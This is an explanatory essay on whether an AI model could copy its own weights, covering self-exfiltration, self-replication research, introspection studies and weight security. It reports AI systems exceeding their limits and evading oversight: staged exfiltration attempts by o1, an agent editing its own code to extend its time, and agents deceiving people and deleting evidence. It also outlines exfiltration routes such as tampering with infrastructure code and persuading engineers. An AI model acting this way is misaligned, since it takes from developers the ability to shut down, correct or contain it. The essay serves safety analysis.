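# Can an AI model copy itself without knowing its own parameters?

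## The argument that a model cannot copy what it does not know

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Models differ mostly in their weights, or parameters, which are numbers that each set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. A model typically has billions of them. Training, which is very expensive, determines their values. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

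AI researchers worry that a capable enough model might copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control. One reply is that no model could, because no model knows its own weights. Models do lack this knowledge, and a chatbot asked for its four-billionth parameter has nothing to base an answer on. Whether this prevents copying depends on where the weights are and what the model can access.

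### Weights, files and agents

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that weights store statistical relationships learned from the training data, in a form unlike that of a familiar database. Those relationships guide the text the model generates, but they do not give it a table of its own parameters. The model also could not have learned its parameters from the training text, because their final values did not exist until training ended.

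The developer saves a model's parameters to disk as one or more files, whose total size is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A trillion parameters at the same precision would need two terabytes. An operating system copies, renames or deletes these files as it would a film, without interpreting the bytes.

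People could copy the first version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, without knowing any of its parameters. Meta let researchers request the weights and download them. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), that within a couple of weeks someone had leaked them through a file-sharing network, making them available to anyone in the world.

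To run a model, an inference server loads the model's weights from a file into memory. It splits the input text into short pieces, converts them into numbers and puts those through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The server picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights affect every prediction, but they never appear in the text, which is the model's only input. Similarly, people speak without being able to observe the synapses involved.

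On its own, a model can only write. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a harness, the ordinary software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. Suppose the model writes an instruction to list the files in a folder. The harness recognises the instruction, runs it on a computer, and adds the resulting list to the model's next input. The model then writes another instruction based on that list. What the agent can do depends on which computer the harness runs commands on and which credentials it has, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other computers and services. That computer is often not the inference server. For example, the harness may run commands on a programmer's laptop while the weights are in a distant data centre.

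### Why Leike worried about self-exfiltration

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, who then co-led a safety team at OpenAI, argued that the most important question for the risk from misaligned models was whether a model could "steal" its own weights by copying them to an outside machine beyond its owner's control. Misaligned models are those that do not follow their developers' intentions. Leike distinguished this self-exfiltration from theft by outsiders. It also differs from self-replication, in which a model produces a running copy of itself, whether or not the copy escapes anyone's control.

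The concern is who can shut the model down. Leike says a developer controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it, and that the working test for the near future is whether the model runs on the developer's own servers. A model can do harm there too, but the developer can stop it once someone notices. If the model runs on someone else's server, the developer mostly loses that ability, because the server's owner may not answer or cooperate. Leike also thought a leak was probably impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and finding all of them is very hard. The concern hardly applies to models with openly released weights, since they already can't be recalled.

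Leike listed at least three ways a model might get its weights out. It might persuade an employee to take them, trick an employee into doing so, or exploit security flaws in the infrastructure that runs it. The AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) similarly describes a model that could access its weights and copy them elsewhere on the internet, or talk an engineer into sending them. None of these methods requires the model to be able to recite its weights. Leike made nearly the same point when he said that the model would need to know that it is a language model running on inference software. It would not need to know even how many parameters it has, let alone their values.

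In 2023 this was a worry about the future, and Leike described the best models as still bad at the dangerous tasks that evaluators had begun to measure. Models have since come closer to copying themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published experiments on whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with under 30 billion parameters could complete the steps but struggled to get through the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

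### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the sceptic's reply goes like this:

1. To copy something, one must know what one is copying.
2. A language model does not know its own parameters.
3. Therefore a language model cannot copy itself.

People rarely state the argument this neatly. The full title of the thread *Biggest problem with LLMs*, on OpenAI's developer forum, states the second premise broadly: "LLMs don't know anything about how they themselves are built". The conclusion tends to appear when a dramatic test result reaches the news. One such result reached the news in December 2024, after OpenAI disclosed that its o1 model had tried to exfiltrate what a staged test presented as its weights in 2% of cases. Willison quotes the figure in *OpenAI o1 system card*.

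On Hacker News, a commenter called AnotherGoodName found the exercise silly and suspected that the model was only imagining that it ran commands. Another user, jdiff, argued that models cannot exfiltrate themselves because they "do not have access to their own weights". Someone objected that a model might still slip something into code that a developer then runs, on behalf of its successors if not itself. The reply was that it could not, because models "don't know the details of their own implementation". The argument had changed from what a model can access to what it knows, but nobody in the exchange remarked on this.

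Some better-known sceptics doubt these stories for other reasons. Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticizes a claim by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The essay objects that researchers had staged the situation by telling the model to pursue its goal at all costs and planting a company email that revealed the coming shutdown and explained how the model might copy itself. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, adds in the essay that a system can have a goal without developing a drive to preserve itself.

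These objections concern propensity (whether a model would try to copy itself), while the argument from unknown parameters concerns capability (whether it would succeed if it tried). Mitchell's doubts about propensity do not extend to capability. Mitchell warns that systems released with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if they were only playing a role.

### Copying without reading

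A clerk can perfectly photocopy a forty-page contract in a language they cannot read. They need to know which folder to open and where the photocopier is, and they need a key to the records room. Without the key, they could not make the copy however well they read the language. A person can also copy a document about themselves without knowing its contents. For example, someone could photocopy a printout of their own genome without being able to name one letter of it in advance.

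So the premise that copying requires knowing what one copies is false as a general rule. It holds only when the copier has no access to an original. A clerk locked out of the records room, for example, would have to write the contract out from memory, and the accuracy of the copy would depend on what the clerk remembered.

Work on self-reproducing machines led to a similar result long before there were language models. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. The machine needs a description of itself to build from, but if the description is part of the machine, it seems that it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Sipper and Reggia, in *Go Forth*, credit von Neumann with solving this by using a single description twice. The machine first follows the description as building instructions,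 then copies it symbol by symbol as raw data and gives the copy to the new machine.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network of very simple artificial neurons that runs a 27-instruction program in which decoding and copying are separate. Twenty instructions decode the description, and one rewinds the tape that holds it. The remaining six copy the description without decoding any of it. They read a symbol, stop if it is the end marker, and otherwise write it out and go back for the next. The paper proves that the output still matches the network's complete stored form exactly, so every later generation is identical to the first.

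Von Neumann's machine starts with a description of itself. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of the field, counts reproduction by self-examination, which doesn't require that initial description, as an alternative solution to von Neumann's problem. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, addresses an objection that resembles the modern one: a part of a machine "may not comprehend the whole". It answers that a part perhaps cannot do so in a single act, but can inspect the whole machine piece by piece and pass on what it finds, which is all that replication requires. An agent with read access to its own weight file has an easier task, because the operating system routinely reads and copies files.

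*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that, for von Neumann, self-reproduction meant a system making a copy of itself independently of anything else. A sheet of paper does not reproduce itself when someone photocopies it, and neither does a file when the operating system executes a copy command. A sceptic could argue that, by this standard, a model that copied its weights with the help of ordinary software would not have reproduced itself.

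This is a fair point about the theory, but it should not reassure a developer. Leike's question was whether the weights end up running on a server that the developer does not control, and borrowed machinery gets them there as well as any other kind. Biological viruses also spread by using the machinery of the cells they infect.

The premise that a model does not know its parameters holds up better, although it needs more careful wording than it did in 2024. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, discusses a paper in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked directly on the weights of other, much smaller networks. It could tell from a tiny network's weights which game the network had learned to play, and it improved a 0.8-billion-parameter model's mathematics by editing its weights. Goedecke argues that a good human researcher could have done all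 of this. On this account, the small model struggled with mathematics specifically because it fell into loops on any problem that ran past about 32,000 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text). Later the same month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) extended the idea to a model's own parameters, including the repair of a damaged copy.

Models have begun to understand weights that someone supplies, but they still cannot state them unaided. This work does undermine a looser form of the premise, that weights would be meaningless to a model even when it can read the file.

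### Access is a matter of fact

Whether a model has access to its weights depends on how somebody has set up the particular system, not on what a language model is, and an engineer can grant or remove access by changing a permission. A chatbot with no tools cannot read any file. But if an open-weight model runs on a laptop with a harness that executes commands on that same laptop, the weight file is on the disk and the agent may well be able to read it. Agents that do engineering work inside an AI company fall somewhere between these cases, depending on details that outsiders rarely see.

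The most practical sceptical arguments concern access. In *An Evil Chatbot Clones Itself… Sci-fi or Real Life Threat?* (Mind Matters, 2025), Eugenio Darbesio lists what it takes to copy even a simple file to another server: login credentials, administrator permissions, knowledge of the operating system and file system, and the destination's name and network address. Darbesio adds that a chatbot is a complex application that needs a full installation, so the idea of one cloning itself out of nowhere is about as credible as Darbesio logging in to NASA and launching a rocket to Mars.

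The list is sensible, but it doesn't include parameter values. Every item is either access or knowledge of the setting, such as where a file is and what machine one is working on. Darbesio also grants that system managers move complex applications between servers every day. The part about installation matters because a copied weight file needs inference software and a machine with enough memory before it can run. But Leike had considered that too, and thought the model would only have to install and debug inference code that it had stolen or that was freely available, which takes general software skill.

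jdiff also offered the forum a thought experiment. Imagine having to write code that will find and use a file of perhaps 100 gigabytes on an unfamiliar computer, without knowing the file's name, location or format, and without ever seeing what the code did. Put like that, it does look hopeless. One reader answered with a childhood memory of dialling into strange computers by modem at the age of ten, knowing almost nothing, and learning each system by poking at it. The difference, jdiff replied, was that those computers responded, whereas a language model gets no feedback at all.

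The argument is wrong about agents, though it was reasonable for a chatbot whose code a user might or might not paste into a terminal. An agent's harness provides feedback by returning the result of each command as the model's next input, so a model that does not know where a file is can search for it. Not knowing the setting is therefore a much weaker barrier than not having permission.

Asking a model what it can access does not settle the question. *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* (Salib, 2025) recounts a staged test in which a model executed code to transfer what it had been led to treat as its weights. When a user asked what had happened, it replied, "I don't have the ability to directly copy myself to other systems". *AI Gone Rogue* (Singh) reproduces a post in which a member of the public, reacting to the o1 story, was equally sure that the model lacks "these hacking administrative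 abilities". Both statements are about permissions on particular machines, which can be checked by inspecting those machines.

In Leike's first way out, the model urges an engineer with access to the weights to take them out. This could work even if the model could neither state its weights nor open the file, because the engineer has the necessary access.

### What to ask of a reported case

Reports that a model "copied itself" cover very different events, and three questions help to tell them apart. The first is what the model knew. Knowing its parameters is different from knowing its setting, and it matters whether the model worked out the setting or found it in a planted email. The second is what the model could reach, through its own tools and credentials or through people it could influence. The third is whose weights moved.

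That last question is easy to forget because the word "itself" seems to answer it. Sometimes the model copies a dummy file that a test has labelled as its weights, and sometimes no weights move at all. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a July 2026 post about OpenAI's agents, pointed out that a model might hide copies of its harness, supplied with credentials or money, on the company's own servers. Checking whether the weights had left would not detect this. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. The Express Tribune's account describes small "weight-based replicators" as a separate development, expected soon after small models first manage to replicate on their own.

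The weights that a model copies may also belong to a different model. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (May 2026) reported that models in a test by Palisade Research, an American research group, had broken into computers and copied themselves. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish. Either those weights had left their developers' servers, which would have been a serious security breach, or the models had copied some other model's weights.

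## Copying from knowledge alone: what a model can reproduce without its weight file

A model that cannot access its weight file could still try to reproduce itself from memory, either by stating its parameters one by one or by building a new model that behaves the same way. The sceptic's argument that a model cannot copy itself without knowing its parameters is strongest here, and most of it is correct.

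### Reciting 27 billion numbers

The 27-billion-parameter model's file occupies 54 gigabytes. A parameter such as −0.01734 takes about five tokens to write in decimal, so the whole list would take about 135 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would need about 43 years to write it out. An ordinary gigabit connection can transfer the file in a little over seven minutes.

The real obstacle is that the model does not know its parameters, so it has nothing to recite. Recitation itself could take much less than 43 years. A thousand instances of the model, each reciting its own share, would finish in 16 days. A denser code would also help. A 16-bit parameter can take at most 65,536 values, and many models have more tokens than that in their vocabulary, so each parameter could be written as one token and a single instance would need less than nine years.

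A model could not copy itself by guessing its weights either. Networks tolerate some errors in their weights, but how many depends on how large the errors are and where they fall. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took a copy of Qwen3.5 27B, a model of exactly this size, and overwrote eight rows of a single matrix with very strong noise. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 58.5% to zero. Weaker noise did not break it. Capping the outsized values in that matrix, without restoring the originals, brought accuracy back to 55%. So a copy can still work with small errors, or with wrong values in a few places, provided none is far out of range. But a model that guessed all 27 billion numbers would produce something like an untrained network, even if every guess fell in the right general range.

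### Why the numbers do not fit in memory

A model's training text cannot contain its final parameters. Training the model further on a printout of its own weights would not solve this, because every training step changes the weights and makes the printout out of date. The printout would also be far too long for the model to memorise.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much arbitrary data a language model can hold. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount of information in such strings is also easy to calculate. The better a trained model predicts a string, the fewer bits a compression program needs to store it with the model's help. The researchers counted the bits saved as memorised, and enlarged the dataset until the total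 stopped rising. For GPT-type models, this ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Models in that format had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter, so a model that memorised only its own weights could hold about 22% of them. For the 27-billion-parameter model, that would be just under 12 of the 54 gigabytes, with no room left for language. The share is even smaller at 32 bits, because the amount to reproduce doubles, while capacity in these experiments rose only to 3.83 bits per parameter.

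The 22% is a rough figure because it extrapolates to 27 billion parameters from the models in the capacity table, which had between 80,000 and 7 million. Other measurements give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up with random labels.

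Trained weights are not purely random, so a model might be able to memorise them in a shortened form. People who run models on small machines also often compress them to about four bits per parameter, which brings the file much closer to the measured capacity, although Morris and colleagues did not test that format. Neither point is enough to let a model recite its own weights. The weights would have to fit in a small part of its capacity, because the model also has to remember everything else it can do.

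### Programs that print themselves

It is tempting to go further and say that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. That is false, and programmers have known it for decades. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trace the name to Douglas Hofstadter, who took it from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. An English version goes like this:

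Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction reproduces its text. The words outside the quotation marks are the steps to follow, and the words inside are the material to use. Because the material appears in the result twice, once bare and once in quotation marks, the text doesn't need a description of its description. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine works in the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* shows that the two match part for part, with one piece of the quine acting as the builder and another as the copier. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* cites Kleene's recursion theorem, by which every universal computer has quines, programs that print their own text.

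So logic alone cannot prove the sceptic right. But a quine works because its author arranged for one half to repeat the other, and training does not arrange a language model's weights that way. Chang and Lipson nevertheless tried to train a neural network to output its own weights.

The network could not output all its weights at once, because it had more weights than outputs. A last layer with A inputs and B outputs alone contains A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is greater than one. The network instead output one weight at a time, taking the weight's position as input and returning its value. It had 20,100 parameters, less than a millionth as many as the model in the recitation example.

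Chang and Lipson scored their network by adding up the squared differences between its actual weights and its predictions of them, so a perfect quine would score zero. The score was 90.16 before training and 32.10 after ordinary training. The best method alternated training with a step that replaced the network's weights with its own predictions, and it reached 0.86, an average error of 0.0065 per weight. When they used the replacement step without training, the network quickly shrank towards a trivial solution in which every weight is zero and predicting the weights takes no knowledge.

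Even this approximate copy relied on a layer of fixed random numbers that the network did not have to reproduce. That layer connects 20,100 possible input positions to 100 units, so it holds about two million numbers, a hundred times as many as the network learned to output. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects more broadly that neural network quines depend on outside machinery for both training and replication, so it is hard to argue that they truly replicate themselves.

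A network that must state its own weights also does worse at other tasks. Chang and Lipson trained a slightly larger network both to classify images of handwritten digits and to predict its own weights. It classified 90.41% of the images correctly, against 96.33% for an identical network trained only to classify. As training went on, its classification improved but its predictions of its own weights got worse. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) reports that such self-replicating networks could no longer do their other tasks after some generations, because each copy was imperfect. Later ones remained stable over many generations, partly because their designers let them copy some of the weights exactly.

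### What models do know about themselves

Experiments on introspection have found that language models have some knowledge of their behaviour and of their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. These findings do not show that a model knows its weights. Activations change with every input while the weights stay fixed, and even a perfect report of the activations would not be a report of the weights that produced them.

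In an influential early study, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further) to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the answer to a given prompt would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and compared the two models' predictions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. One explanation they suggest is that the model internally works out what it would answer and then identifies the feature in question, which would use the weights without stating any of them. The advantage held only for simple tasks, and models struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories.

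Without such training, models show little sign of self-knowledge, even about their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was just as high, at 0.28, when the same question was about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. Frontier models showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

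*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments Anthropic ran in 2025 to test whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The experimenters recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 got both right about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

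Later work has questioned how much even these successes show. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. The four open-weight models they tested often reported an injection anyway, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment exactly because outsiders cannot access the activations of Anthropic's models.

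In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues had a model read nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one. Under the most favourable settings, OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. A very simple classifier reading the model's activations did better, and it also beat chance on a network with random, untrained weights. A disturbance apparently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that models can have special access to their own states on some tasks, though not reliably. Another review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed.

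A model can also be right about itself without introspecting. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it was trained to say so. Similarly, a model might correctly state how many parameters it has because it read the number somewhere, without knowing any of their values.

Two lines of work come closer to the weights. In the first, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that lets a fine-tuned model describe how the fine-tuning changed it. The model can accurately describe a hidden behaviour, for example, but nobody could rebuild the weights from these verbal descriptions.

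In the other study, by Fan and colleagues, the model did obtain actual values. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B the damaged copy of itself and tools for inspecting and editing that copy's weights, and told it only that some values were corrupt. The model first looked at the copy's activations and guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers, but edits based on that guess failed. It then ran code to measure the matrices one by one and found the matrix the researchers had damaged, in layer 30, roughly halfway through the network. The largest value in that matrix was 1,397 times the median. The model learned this by measuring the file, as an engineer would, and someone had to give it access first.

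### Passing on a recipe

A model could also reproduce without stating its weights, by passing on instructions for training a new model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares this with other ways a language model might reproduce. Hintze, who studies artificial life, wanted to know whether language models could meet a Darwinian definition of life, which requires copies that vary and pass on their variations.

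| Way of reproducing | What the new model inherits | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | All the weights, exactly | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writing out a training program | The text of the program | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copying the weights with random changes | The weights, slightly altered | A file copy | Populations die out, stop changing or improve only a little |
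| Teaching a new model from the parent's output | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Billions of tokens and days of computing | The program survives almost intact, the knowledge only in part |
| Copying the weights, then fine-tuning the copy | The weights and a collection of training text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

Hintze calls the training program a genome. As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome is both run as a program and copied as text. Software around the model runs the genome, which builds a new network and trains it to reproduce the genome's text. The software then prompts the new network, which should write out the genome, and the cycle repeats. Each child network learns its weights through training instead of inheriting them from its parent.

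The first such model, the ancestor of the others, had 1,185,409 parameters and a genome of 1,791 bytes. Hintze followed it for three generations and drew 20 genomes from each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies (72% overall). The rest contained wrong characters, and all of these errors were fatal, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. In a version padded with comments that the computer ignores, one harmless error survived, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

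This works because the genome is tiny compared with the network. At 1,791 bytes, it takes up about a hundredth of a bit per parameter, far below any of the measured capacities. The ancestor can easily memorise the genome, but not its own full set of weights. However, the resulting model can only output the program that made it.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestor's genome while working as Hintze's coding assistant. To test whether other models could do the same, Hintze described the task to nine flagship models and allowed each up to five attempts, with a report on what had gone wrong after each failure. Five of the nine wrote a genome that replicated and whose offspring also replicated. Two others tried and failed, one was unavailable, and the provider's content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5 itself. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also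 succeeded, and the smaller of the two had 27 billion. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally, all with at most 30 billion parameters, succeeded.

Several current models can write a program that makes a self-replicating language model, without knowing any of their own parameters, but the model they produce is different from themselves and vastly simpler. If one of these tiny replicators ended up on somebody else's server, the flagship model that wrote it would not have escaped.

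### Teaching a successor

To do what the parent does, the child has to learn what the parent knows, which is more than any genome could carry. Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, learned from about 36 trillion tokens of text. It no longer has that text and did not store it word for word, so the child can only learn from what the parent produces.

Hintze tested this on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models available. The model was too small to write its own genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to recite one. The genome's program had this parent model generate a large body of text, then built a child network of the same design with random weights and trained it to match the parent's predictions. At each point in the text, the child learned from the parent's probabilities for every possible next token, which are much more informative than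 the text alone. The child was also trained on reciting the genome.

After about a billion tokens of teaching, most of the genomes the child wrote worked, and many were exact. It recovered much less of its parent's general ability. Hintze found that after two billion tokens, the child scored about a third as far above chance as its parent on seven standard benchmarks. The child matched its parent best on text like the parent's own output and less closely on text that differed more from it. Hintze expects every further generation to lose more, since models that learn from other models' output tend to lose whatever is rare in it.

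Teaching this one child took about two days on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Renting an H200 for two days costs $100 to $200, which a hobbyist could afford, but the result is a poor copy of a very small model. Hintze estimates that teaching a child with ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that a population of 100 such children would occupy a consumer card for about four and a half years.

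More teaching would help, but it is unclear how much. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits equally well and has no ceiling. These projections are tentative because Hintze tested only one model and measured only the first generation.

Hintze considers the method infeasible for large models for now, because of both the computation required and the quality of the copies. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, so the same two billion tokens would take around 90 days on one H200, even if the model fitted on it. A larger model also has more to pass on, so its child would probably need more tokens to reach even a third of the parent's margin. No model has yet both written a replicator and taught a child.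 The smallest that could write a replicator had 27 billion parameters, while Hintze had the resources to teach a child only at 0.6 billion. Hintze acknowledges that cheaper hardware and better algorithms could change this.

Teaching doesn't require the weight file, but it still requires a good deal of access. The model must be able to run programs and use a powerful processor for days, and something must record the probabilities behind its output. Hintze points out that current large models need so much computing power that it would be easy to detect them spreading covertly.

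Copying the file avoids nearly all of this. Hintze treats it as an exact process that takes few resources, and cites experiments at Fudan University in which agents had done it. Hintze considers this exactness a defect because perfect copies cannot evolve. In one of Hintze's own experiments, however, exact copying was itself a product of evolution. Populations of tiny models copied their own weights with small random changes, and at the highest rate of change most populations died out. Twelve survived because they evolved to disable the step that made the changes, after which they copied their weights perfectly.

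An exact copy is an advantage for a model trying to escape its developer. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a gigabit connection can transfer them without loss in about ten seconds.

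## Where a hosted model's weights are kept and what could reach them

A model can copy its weight file only if it can read that file. Most people use the strongest models over the internet. The companies that offer them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights on their own servers and do not publish them. An agent based on such a model can run thousands of commands for a customer without any of them reaching a computer that holds its weights.

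### Three machines

In *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how an AI company would normally set up an agent in its data centre. He expects the work to be split among three computers. The inference server holds the weights and generates text, a second machine runs the harness (which he calls the scaffold), and a third, the execution machine, runs the agent's code.

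For example, if an engineer asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing, the harness sends the request to the inference server, which returns text that includes a command. The harness passes the command to the execution machine, which runs it and returns the error message. The harness then includes that message in the model's next input.

The agent therefore acts on the execution machine, while the weights are on the inference server. Even with full control of the execution machine, the agent would not find its weights there. Its only normal connection to the inference server is through the harness, and that connection carries text in both directions.

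When a Claude agent runs commands on Shlegeris's laptop, the model is running in Anthropic's data centre. Shlegeris complains that people nonetheless talk about "the machine that the AI agent is running on" as if there were only one. The laptop has no special access to the data centre, so the agent could try to hack its way in but would have no advantage over any other outside hacker.

Hosted models provide the sceptic's strongest argument. A hosted model that works on a customer's computer cannot copy itself with any ordinary command because it lacks access to its weight file, not because it doesn't know its parameters. It could know the file's name, location and exact size and still be unable to open it.

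Companies have reasons other than security to keep the machines apart. Inference needs expensive specialised hardware, which runs most efficiently when it processes many users' requests together. Shlegeris thinks the separation is likely even if everyone involved is fairly careless.

Some set-ups run the harness and the agent's commands on the same machine. Shlegeris's personal agent does this on his laptop, which is convenient for one person but hard to scale up. The Japanese company Sakana AI also ran its automated researcher's code on the machine that ran the harness. Sakana's agent edited its own code to give itself more time, and on other occasions it started too many processes or filled the disk and crashed the computer. An agent in this position can interfere with its harness, including any safety checks there, but this gives it no more access to its weights unless they are on the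 same machine too.

### How the weights could come within reach

The machines are separated in this way when nobody is attacking them. To find out how attackers might get past the separation, the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts 38 methods of attack into nine classes, ranging from stolen credentials and weaknesses in access controls to physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of employees. RAND looked for real-world uses of each method and could provide direct evidence for all but a few.

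RAND concentrated on the weights because they contain the results of the whole training process. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing alone, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how the parts of the network fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. So the copier does need some knowledge of the model, but can get it from other sources, and might even be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the stolen weights.

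RAND was concerned with human attackers, but a model trying to copy its own weights would face many of the same barriers. The model might start from a better position than they would, because its developer may already be using it for work inside the company.

The simplest way for a model to reach its weights is for someone to put them on the machine where it runs code. Shlegeris expects that some AI research will require this, for example when agents experiment on the models themselves. For most other work, the agent can send requests to the shared inference server, where the company can monitor them. Once an agent has the weights, by default nothing restricts what it does with them, just as with an employee. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted read access. Companies can therefore provide copy-resistant interfaces, which let people and programs use the weights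 without being able to take them away.

An agent with the weights on its execution machine would still need a way to send them out and somewhere to put them. Shlegeris sees little reason to give such a machine a connection that could upload so much data, and points out that most people don't have an outside server ready to receive a giant file.

**Credentials found or misused.** An agent may find a password or key left on its execution machine, or misuse one it received for a different task. The damage it can do depends on what the credential unlocks. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), a log of changes to the company's voluntary safety policy, includes controls planned in October 2024 to limit such damage. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, with as few permissions as possible. They would also have to give a reason, get another employee's approval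 and confirm the request with a physical security device. An agent that found one employee's password would then lack most of what it needed. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as bait, so that any attempt to open them would reveal an intruder.

**Compromised infrastructure.** An agent could also attack the inference server or change the software that runs on it. Shlegeris considers a direct attack fairly easy to prevent, since inference servers have no need to open connections to the outside. Changing the software is more worrying because, if AI agents do most of the programming at an AI company, they will write code that eventually runs on the machines with the weights. Shlegeris thinks tampering with this code or the infrastructure is probably an agent's best way to exfiltrate itself without help from employees. Anthropic's planned controls included mandatory review of such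 code, which would help only if the reviewers, human or AI, could recognise a harmful change.

**People who act for the model.** Leike's worry that a model might persuade or trick an engineer has become less speculative. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in its tests had targeted real people. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source software project. Fortune (2026) adds that the Mythos agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then deleted the evidence.

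Security measures are weakest against people who already have access, though persuading an AI company's employee to steal model weights is different from persuading a stranger to accept some code. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it was meant to stop. In May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. An employee with the skill to get around the controls would be hard to stop, whether a foreign government or a model had persuaded them.

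RAND also defines five security levels, according to the attackers a company should be able to resist:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those organisations in their top-priority operations |

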